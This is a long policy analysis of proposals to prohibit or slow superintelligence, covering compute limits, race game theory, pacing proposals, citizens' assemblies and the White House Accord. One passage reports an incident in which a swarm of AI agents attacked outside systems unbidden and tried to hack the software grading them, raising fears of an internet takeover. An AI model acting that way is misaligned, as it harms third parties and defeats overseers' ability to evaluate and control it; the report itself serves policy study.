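A government that can't decide whether to prohibit superintelligence imposes no prohibition. The Statement's supporters have to win under this default before they can replace it. Political pressure has grown but is still far from producing a law. In September 2026, a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". FLI's policy director responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) by urging immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

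### Objections to an undefined prohibition

The AI policy analyst Dean Ball called the Statement counterproductive because it doesn't say how anyone would enforce it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post in favour of signing, recounts the argument that followed. Ball thought any actual policy would need a global organisation with enormous power, which few signatories would have happily endorsed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

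Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to enforce. Both are right. A vague demand can be a reasonable way to start a campaign, as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued when he said that much work remained, but enforcement requires rules specific enough for an inspector to know which computers to switch off.

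The organisers have since concentrated on AI self-improvement, which is easier to observe. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the institute's co-founders join the psychologist Steven Pinker and others in opposing Anthropic's work on self-improving AI. An inspector could check whether AI is writing a developer's code, but a rule against it would affect work that companies already do every day. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of its own code, according to the same announcement.

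The most detailed answer to Ball comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which they measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

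- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need no permission.

The coalition would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. This cap fits well with the limits on computation. If each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these could make a small amount of computation more dangerous.

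This design shows that a specific prohibition can be written, but it departs from the Statement by putting the agreement under an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that the rules can change quickly. To be faithful to the Statement, the agreement would also have to bind the council to a scientific finding and some form of public vote.

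### Lost benefits and a permanent veto

Many signatories say that the world can have most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence, through tools for specific problems in areas such as medicine and energy. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models. But its upper limit on computation is below what went into some 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A limit set that low to be sure of preventing superintelligence would also stop many systems that are not superintelligent. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think the alternative is a serious chance of extinction, and a reader who thinks that chance is much lower has good reason to reject the trade.

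Another worry is that the prohibition would never end. A commenter on the blog post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had met both conditions before people built it, and probably none had. But people could correct their mistakes with cars and chemicals after the first accidents, and societies require approval in advance where early mistakes can do serious harm, as with new medicines.

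The commenter is right, however, that a small group could block superintelligence permanently if "broad consensus" meant that almost no scientist objected. Ball, more oddly, said that he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but that the phrase about proving safety troubled him. Kokotajlo had assumed that the phrase was there to reassure people like Ball. Governments could make the veto less permanent without making it meaningless by publishing the tests a project must pass, scheduling a review every few years and requiring objecting scientists to give reasons that others can examine.

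### Showing that something is safe before it exists

Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of controlling AI to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, tests on weaker systems won't show whether those problems have been solved, and testing the more capable systems would risk an irreversible failure. This is a strong reason for a prohibition, but it also makes it hard to see how scientists could ever agree to lift one.

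The blog post says that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that reducing the risk to a tolerable level would be enough, as it is for most other technologies. Bengio wants scientists to go further and find out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Either way, a consensus would have to rest on an explanation of why a design stays under control. Scientists would trust the explanation more if it had correctly predicted the behavior of a series of weaker systems, including behavior that surprised people who didn't accept it.

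Ball doubted that such research could continue under a prohibition. The Scher design would allow some of it, since researchers could study existing models and train new ones below the upper limit. If the explanation held for those models, governments could raise the limit in steps and check the explanation's predictions at each one. But each step would bring researchers closer to a system they did not yet know how to control, and somebody would have to decide whether the evidence from one step justified the next.

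## Keeping an agreement while rivals compete

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Several heads of AI companies also called for a slower pace that autumn, while their companies kept competing. People can all prefer a slower pace and still race, because each one's best choice may depend on what the others will do.

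### Two games

Suppose that companies A and B each choose between restraint, which means taking the time to make new models safe, and racing. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and a higher number is better. One possibility is a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise.

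Now change one number, so that racing against a restrained rival pays 3 instead of 5. The result is a *stag hunt*:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Each hunter would rather share the stag and leaves for a hare only if they stop trusting the others to stay. Likewise, if two rivals are each sure that the other will show restraint, neither has a reason to cheat.

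Suppose A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*. If A shows restraint too, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If A races, it gets 3 whatever B does. Restraint is worth choosing only if 4*p* is at least 3, so A must think B is at least 75 per cent likely to show restraint. At 70 per cent, restraint gives A 2.8 on average, so even a company that sincerely wants a slowdown will race.

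Having more rivals makes this harder. Suppose A has four rivals, any one of which can ruin the slowdown by defecting. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of restraint, the chance that all four restrain is about 66 per cent. To give A the required confidence, each would have to be about 93 per cent reliable. A needs less confidence if restraining alone is less harmful to it. With two companies, if restraining alone gave A a payoff of 2 instead of 0, a 50 per cent chance of the other's restraint would be enough.

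### Amodei's proposals

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. There had also been an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

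1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

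Altman made the same pledge about evaluators, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, did not agree.

These statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that plans to race gains 2 points if its rival believes its promise and restrains, so it has a reason to say that it agrees. In the stag hunt above, a company that races gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by lying. An outsider therefore has to know which game the companies are playing to judge how far to trust their statements.

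Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, and Anthropic took some in November. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it at once. Parekh reports that over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

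The 14 days are about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure to keep pace in the race. A company might behave this way if it wanted a shared slowdown but was less than 75 per cent confident in its rivals, or if it wanted credit for caution while giving up little.

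Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that restraint also brings rewards. Under what he calls the "Race to the Top", job candidates and customers favour a company with responsible practices, so its rivals copy them. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, although one morning's trading proves little. If these rewards made lone restraint pay more than 3, no agreement would be necessary. Amodei evidently doesn't think they are that large, because he asks for a law with five elements:

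- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
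- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

A law can change the payoffs by fining any company that races. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine worth more than 1 point creates a stag hunt, because racing against a restrained rival now pays less than the 4 points from mutual restraint. A fine worth more than 3 points makes restraint the better choice even if the rival races. The companies don't need to trust each other, but a government must be able to detect racing and enforce the fine against every company that matters.

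Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants the benefits of AI, thinks developers can build it safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

### A citizens' assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang, who is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister, see a race among companies in the United States inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one. Landemore and Tang regard both races as stag hunts and conclude that the players need a world authority to coerce them less than they need assurance that the others will cooperate.

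Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators with access to the companies can begin to provide the verification, but the companies bring in these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply. A rival company therefore has reason to doubt the result, and a rival government has even more. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness, with members who reflect humanity's diversity and are independent of both the companies and national governments. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) made a similar case eighteen months earlier, when organisers were setting up a global assembly that would start with climate change.

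If evaluators at Anthropic report that the company kept to its 14-day wait, OpenAI may suspect them of protecting their access, and officials in Beijing may suspect them of serving American interests. Members of an assembly chosen by lot from many countries would have no contract to lose. They could question the evaluators in public, ask why a threshold was set where it was, and say whether the answers satisfied them. They could also propose the thresholds, which depend partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, a question that a company's own evaluators have no particular right to settle.

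The assembly's members could not check for cheating themselves, because they could not read training code or tell whether a data centre was running a secret project. Xiyue warns that even giving them the technical details could create new dangers, for example by revealing how to misuse a model. Members would therefore depend on evaluators to carry out inspections and report the results. The assembly could make true reports more believable, but if the evaluators missed a hidden training run, it would vouch in good faith for an agreement that somebody had already broken.

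Keeping the assembly independent of governments would also be difficult. Members would return home afterwards, and a Chinese member who had publicly doubted a Chinese company might face consequences in China. A government could refuse to let organisers hold the lottery. Even with a free and varied membership, the assembly's verdict might not raise a defence ministry's estimate of *p*, because officials who distrust foreign inspectors may give little weight to ordinary foreigners who have listened to those inspectors.

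An assembly also needs a way to penalize defection. In August, Landemore suggested that countries and companies that defected from a publicly written constitution for AI, or refused to take part, could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential supplies of chips and computing power. Such penalties would work like the fine described above. But an assembly doesn't control the supply of chips, so the governments and companies that do would have to impose the penalty, and some of them are competing to develop AI themselves.

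### Whether the race is a stag hunt

This proposal depends on what a company or country gains by racing while its rivals hold back. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether a company or country agrees depends on how likely it thinks ruin is.

For instance, suppose a lead is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster, and the other payoffs stay the same. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 40 per cent values the lead at 3 on average, and is in the stag hunt shown earlier. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent values the lead at 4.5, which is more than the 4 from joint restraint, and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at 20 per cent. So two people can agree on the value of winning and of restraint and still be playing different games because they disagree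 about the danger.

Some powerful people talk as if leading in AI were worth more than keeping an agreement. Hendrix reports that President Trump, asked about the slowdown in September, said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, a trustworthy witness who confirmed that China was holding back would only show him that the United States could win.

A single player who would race whatever the others do is enough to spoil a stag hunt, because the best reply for a player with stag-hunt payoffs is then to race as well. Better information about the first player only makes the second more certain of this. An assurance mechanism therefore works only once everyone able to race alone fears the outcome. Those who don't fear it can be persuaded of the risk or deterred by a penalty large enough to change their payoffs.

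The tables also give both players the same reward for restraint, but real competitors are unequal. A slowdown that preserves everyone's current position suits the leader. If a company in fourth place got only 2 from joint restraint, it would prefer to race for 3 even if it trusted its rivals completely. It might accept a slowdown that let it catch up, but the leader might refuse those terms.

Landemore and Tang are probably right about some of the people involved. Amodei writes as though he is in a stag hunt, and so do the 1,300 employees who asked for an international slowdown. The evidence for whole companies and governments is much weaker. One test would be whether Anthropic's rivals adopt a similar waiting period once evaluators confirm that Anthropic has kept to its own, because in a stag hunt that confirmation should make them more willing to follow.

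### Who should set the terms

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, responded to calls for regulation by saying that companies are free to slow down without new rules. Nothing stops Anthropic from waiting 90 days instead of 14. In a stag hunt, rivals who trusted one another enough could slow down together without a law. A voluntary slowdown would also avoid the risk of a badly written rule that is hard to repeal.

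Sacks's answer leaves each company free to slow down alone, but doing so may be worthwhile only if they all do it. The companies lack a reason to expect their rivals to slow down too, and a binding rule would give them one. They may also not be allowed to agree to slow down together. Joint decisions by rivals to hold back their products raise concerns under competition law because cartels do the same thing. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most effective forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

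In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects from the other side. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them whenever they get in its way. At the time, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

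Karpf's most specific criticism is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that obstructs them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator working alongside its staff on similar tasks for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may hesitate to offend a future employer. If the evaluators were paid as much as the staff, the money would probably have to come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading books.

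Amodei's November proposals would deal with part of this by making testing compulsory and letting the testers block a model. But the proposals don't settle who chooses the terms, since the head of the leading company is still proposing them. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm. Like Sacks, Khan thinks action is possible without a new law, but she wants regulators to take it.

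An assembly might help most here. Its members could not verify a training run, but they could decide what slowdown would be fair, and they would own no shares in any company that benefits. They might, for example, make the leading company wait longer than the companies behind it, which Amodei has no commercial reason to suggest.

### Doubts about China

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone slowed down by a year or two, they could lose their whole lead. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead.

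His plan therefore depends on slowing China too, either by agreement or by restricting its access to advanced chips. These methods may interfere with each other. The United States can describe its export controls as a way to make its own restraint less risky, but a Chinese official might reasonably see a rival that asks for restraint while trying to stay ahead, and lower his own estimate of *p*.

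Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, which is much the same condition as in the stag hunt. She thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. Each government could rely on inspectors or penalties rather than on the other's intentions. But software is easier to hide than missiles, so inspectors would probably have to watch chips and data centres instead.

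Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judge that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither government could use the hotline to check whether the other is keeping to an agreed limit on the pace of AI development, but officials who have used it to report accidents may find it easier to negotiate a way to check.

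### Whether deliberation is too slow

An assembly can't serve as a witness if the race ends before it meets. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that models that could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, likewise conclude that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up.

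Past assemblies and laws give a sense of the problem:

| Process | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly and vote on abortion | First meeting, October 2016 | Referendum, May 2018 | 19 months |
| French climate convention | First session, October 2019 | Climate law, August 2021 | 22 months |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | Experts appointed, September 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | 10 months |
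| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Law in force, August 2024 | 40 months |

Only the Code of Practice would fit within the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a catastrophic swarm, and it built on an existing law. The European Commission proposed that law, the AI Act, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

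Deliberation by ordinary people took up less of this time than the table suggests. The Irish assembly discussed abortion over five weekends and voted on its recommendations in April 2017. The parliamentary committee, legislation and referendum campaign took the next 13 months. France's convention finished in June 2020, and the French government and parliament took another 14 months to pass the law. Making assemblies faster would therefore save little time unless governments had also agreed in advance what to do with the results.

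One reply to the objection is to keep a standing assembly, so that nobody has to recruit and brief a new one for each decision. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and shared global resources, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. Since their members would already know the subject, they could reconvene quickly. The proposal cites the ten European Citizens' Panels, which brought together about 2,000 randomly selected people from across the EU. However, lobbyists learn the names of a permanent body's members, and the members gradually become specialists who no longer resemble the public. Replacing some of them every few months would reduce both problems, but the newcomers would need to be briefed.

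Another reply is Landemore's plan to begin online. AI models would first consult people around the world and produce a draft within months, showing where regions disagree instead of averaging their views. Participants would then discuss the draft online before the slower assemblies took over. The first stage is feasible, since Anthropic's interviews reached nearly 81,000 people in a week. But the plan relies on AI companies to run the consultation, and Karpf's objection is especially strong if the question is how fast those companies may go. Respondents to a quick survey also can't act as witnesses to who is complying, because they have no chance to examine the evidence.

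Amodei argues instead that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. That is true, but someone would have to slow down before the public had decided anything. The first slowdown could be temporary and lapse on a fixed date unless an assembly endorsed it. Companies would then be accepting a known delay, and the assembly would have a deadline.

The most promising response is to make the agreement before anyone needs it. In the summer of 2026, an open letter called for preparations in case frontier AI needed to be paced. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed over when pacing would be wise and whether to prepare for it. An assembly could spend a year choosing the conditions for a slowdown, and evaluators would then only have to report when one was met. Companies might also find it easier to agree early, while none of them knows which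 would have to stop first.

There may be less time to settle this in advance than it seems. Suppose the agreed trigger were that AI had doubled the speed at which a company's models improve. In November 2026 METR, the non-profit that Anthropic had let in to evaluate it, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that close to the trigger would have a strong interest in how evaluators measured the speed, so the agreement would have to specify the method as well as the threshold.

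## From a stated principle to a workable plan

A promise to let the public decide about AI needs detail, just as a limit on the pace of AI needs a trigger and a way of measuring it. OpenAI's promise has almost no detail. The first of the company's five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is "democratization", which requires OpenAI to give everyone access to AI and to ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and not just by AI labs. Altman doesn't say which decisions are key, and he names no body, date or procedure for making them.

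He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems with governments, international agencies and other developers before going further. This could amount to a promise to stop, but OpenAI would apparently decide when such a period had begun. The company may also change its principles, for example by giving people less freedom in return for more safety, and promises only to be open about when, how and why it does so.

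On the most charitable reading, "democratic processes" means elected legislatures. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports particular AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and asks Congress to make a federal agency evaluate the most capable models. These positions are much more definite than the principle, but the laws cover testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection, not whether to build a system at all. The agenda also repeats the democratization principle without the sentence about key decisions.

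The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* says it is unclear how democratic decisions would work while AI companies spend millions on lobbying. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation was personal and legal, but few of the people meant to share in these decisions could match it.

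OpenAI's 2018 Charter made a more specific commitment. OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first. The Charter suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so outsiders could at least argue about whether a rival had met it. The 2026 principles promise the public a part in deciding, which the Charter did not, but they include no comparable test.

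### Amodei on representative governments

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses similar language. In November 2026, he wrote that the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI was a constant theme of his essays. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) collects his remarks on how this might work. In a February podcast, Amodei suggested that Claude's constitution could involve "systems of representative government having input", but said he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are so slow. When CBS asked in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would give it up to the right combination of governments, then softened this to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which would take years to set up.

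Lovely, a journalist, contrasts those years with Amodei's forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2027. If Amodei is right about both, the technology will arrive before anyone is ready to oversee it. Lovely also objects that a democratic process would start by asking the public whether to build such AI, and that nobody has done so. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's remarks, but he has been more specific elsewhere. In November he proposed a law that would let government testers block a company from training a model. People call both arrangements democratic, but a parliament that comments on a chatbot's constitution has much less power than a government that can stop a training run.

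### Seven questions

Somebody who wants to turn a principle into a plan has to answer seven questions. A phrase in OpenAI's policy agenda provides an example. The agenda supports notifying parents when a teenager who uses a chatbot is in crisis, but only "when appropriate". Suppose OpenAI let the public decide what "appropriate" means. A complete plan might look like this:

1. Which decision? When ChatGPT should alert a parent to a teenager's distress.
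2. Who decides? A panel of 100 parents and teenagers, chosen by lot.
3. By what decision rule? Two thirds of the panel must support the final wording.
4. On what information? OpenAI's figures on false alarms, and evidence from doctors and from young people who are afraid of their parents.
5. By when? 30 June 2027.
6. Who must act on the result? OpenAI, which has 60 days to change the model.
7. What follows if they do not? OpenAI pays a penalty that it accepted in advance.

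A reader may think 100 people are too few, or that teenagers should have their own panel. The plan is specific enough for people to raise such objections and improve it, which they can't do with the phrase "democratic processes".

The answers also affect one another. A two-thirds rule needs a default for when the panel can't agree, so the plan should specify whether ChatGPT would then keep its present rule or stop alerting parents. The deadline is safe only if OpenAI has to hand over its figures in time for the panel to use them.

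Companies tend to leave out the last two answers. OpenAI's collective alignment study had a subject, participants and a method, but OpenAI remained free to reject the results. This kind of consultation can still improve a rule, but it doesn't let the public decide what the rule is.

A plan can answer all seven questions without being democratic. For example, a company could name its chief executive as the person who decides and set a deadline for the decision. The questions show whether a plan could work, but judging whether the right people are deciding still requires the arguments from legitimacy and knowledge.

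### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Despite its name, the Accord deals with the frontier models that companies already train and sell, not with whether anyone should build AI that greatly outperforms people.

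Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
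- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the text creates no legal requirements. Trump called the text "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

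The signatories and their allies disagree about what the Accord means. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The Accord's wording about future laws is loose enough for both men to support.

The Accord set no dates. In October, the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. That period should end around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted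 in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies finally agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
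- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying.

These dates make the Accord much easier to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a report. The commitment to a board review is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold it.

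The auditors' test is also weak. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could set an alarm to sound only after a model has broken into 100 outside computers. If the alarm then sounds, it is operating as intended, and the auditor has to pass it. The minimum standards due in January could prevent this, but they are internal, so a company may be able to choose a low one.

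Nobody outside the government and the six companies gets a vote. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, without naming any members. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Outsiders have trouble even following what the government does. It had kept confidential the framework it uses to review frontier models, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

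### Landemore's three stages

Landemore's plan, published in August 2026, almost reverses the Accord's priorities. She describes in detail how billions of people could take part but says much less about deadlines and duties. The plan has three stages, and each can improve on the one before.

In the first stage, AI companies use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Landemore thinks only these companies can reach enough people quickly, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. Within months, the models draft a short statement of what a large share of humanity wants.

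Next, people discuss the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators. They can comment on recommendations or replace them, and they check the reasons the models generated. As evidence that this could work, Landemore cites a 2022 Meta forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality.

Finally, countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results go to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly, so that technology companies don't end up owning a process they began. Governments would have to provide money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results.

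The order is meant to deal with uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives early, the world at least has the draft, and if it arrives late, the assemblies have time to correct the draft.

Landemore acknowledges that the draft's respondents might not represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have biases. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. If such a model summarised what people want from AI in elderly care, it might give too little weight to religious duty. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to record their disagreements, though this would help only where the models disagree.

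She also defends an imperfect start by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But that correction was slow in the United States, where the constitution took effect in 1789 and guaranteed women the vote only in 1920. If the draft influenced a decision to build superintelligence, there might be no later generation able to correct it.

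### Comparing the three

| Question | OpenAI's principles | Landemore's consultation | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | "Key decisions about AI" | What AI should and shouldn't do, and who should govern it | How companies check the safety of frontier models |
| Who decides? | Not only AI labs | Chatbot users, then online groups, then assemblies and voters | Each company, with checks by its auditor and board |
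| By what decision rule? | None given | Broad acceptance, with no threshold | Controls must operate as the company intended |
| On what information? | None given | Survey answers, then discussion, then assembly hearings | Reports from internal teams and auditors |
| By when? | No date | A draft within months, with no date for the assemblies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who must act on the result? | OpenAI, by implication | Governments and companies that commit to it | The six companies |
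| What follows if they do not? | Nothing stated | Damaged reputation, and possible loss of chips and joint research | Nothing stated, though laws may follow |

The Accord is clearest about dates and duties, probably because its demands are the smallest. Companies can promise to hire auditors by a certain day because they control their own hiring and don't give up any control by doing it. Landemore wants them to share decisions about what AI is for, and none of the companies she addresses controls the whole process.

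The most serious gap in Landemore's plan is the decision rule. She wants a text that most people in the world would find acceptable, but doesn't say what happens if most people in the United States or China reject it. Requiring a majority of both voters and countries, like Switzerland's double majority, would fill this gap without changing her design.

None of the three plans specifies who could force a company to obey. Landemore's comes closest, but her assembly couldn't impose the penalties itself. All three therefore rely on companies keeping promises they could break.

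### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The best evidence comes from an earlier agreement, the eight voluntary commitments that President Biden's White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They scored a company 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

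The average score was 53 per cent, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent (25 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent (four), although Apple had had only five months. The top six, each with at least 60 per cent, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum.

Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

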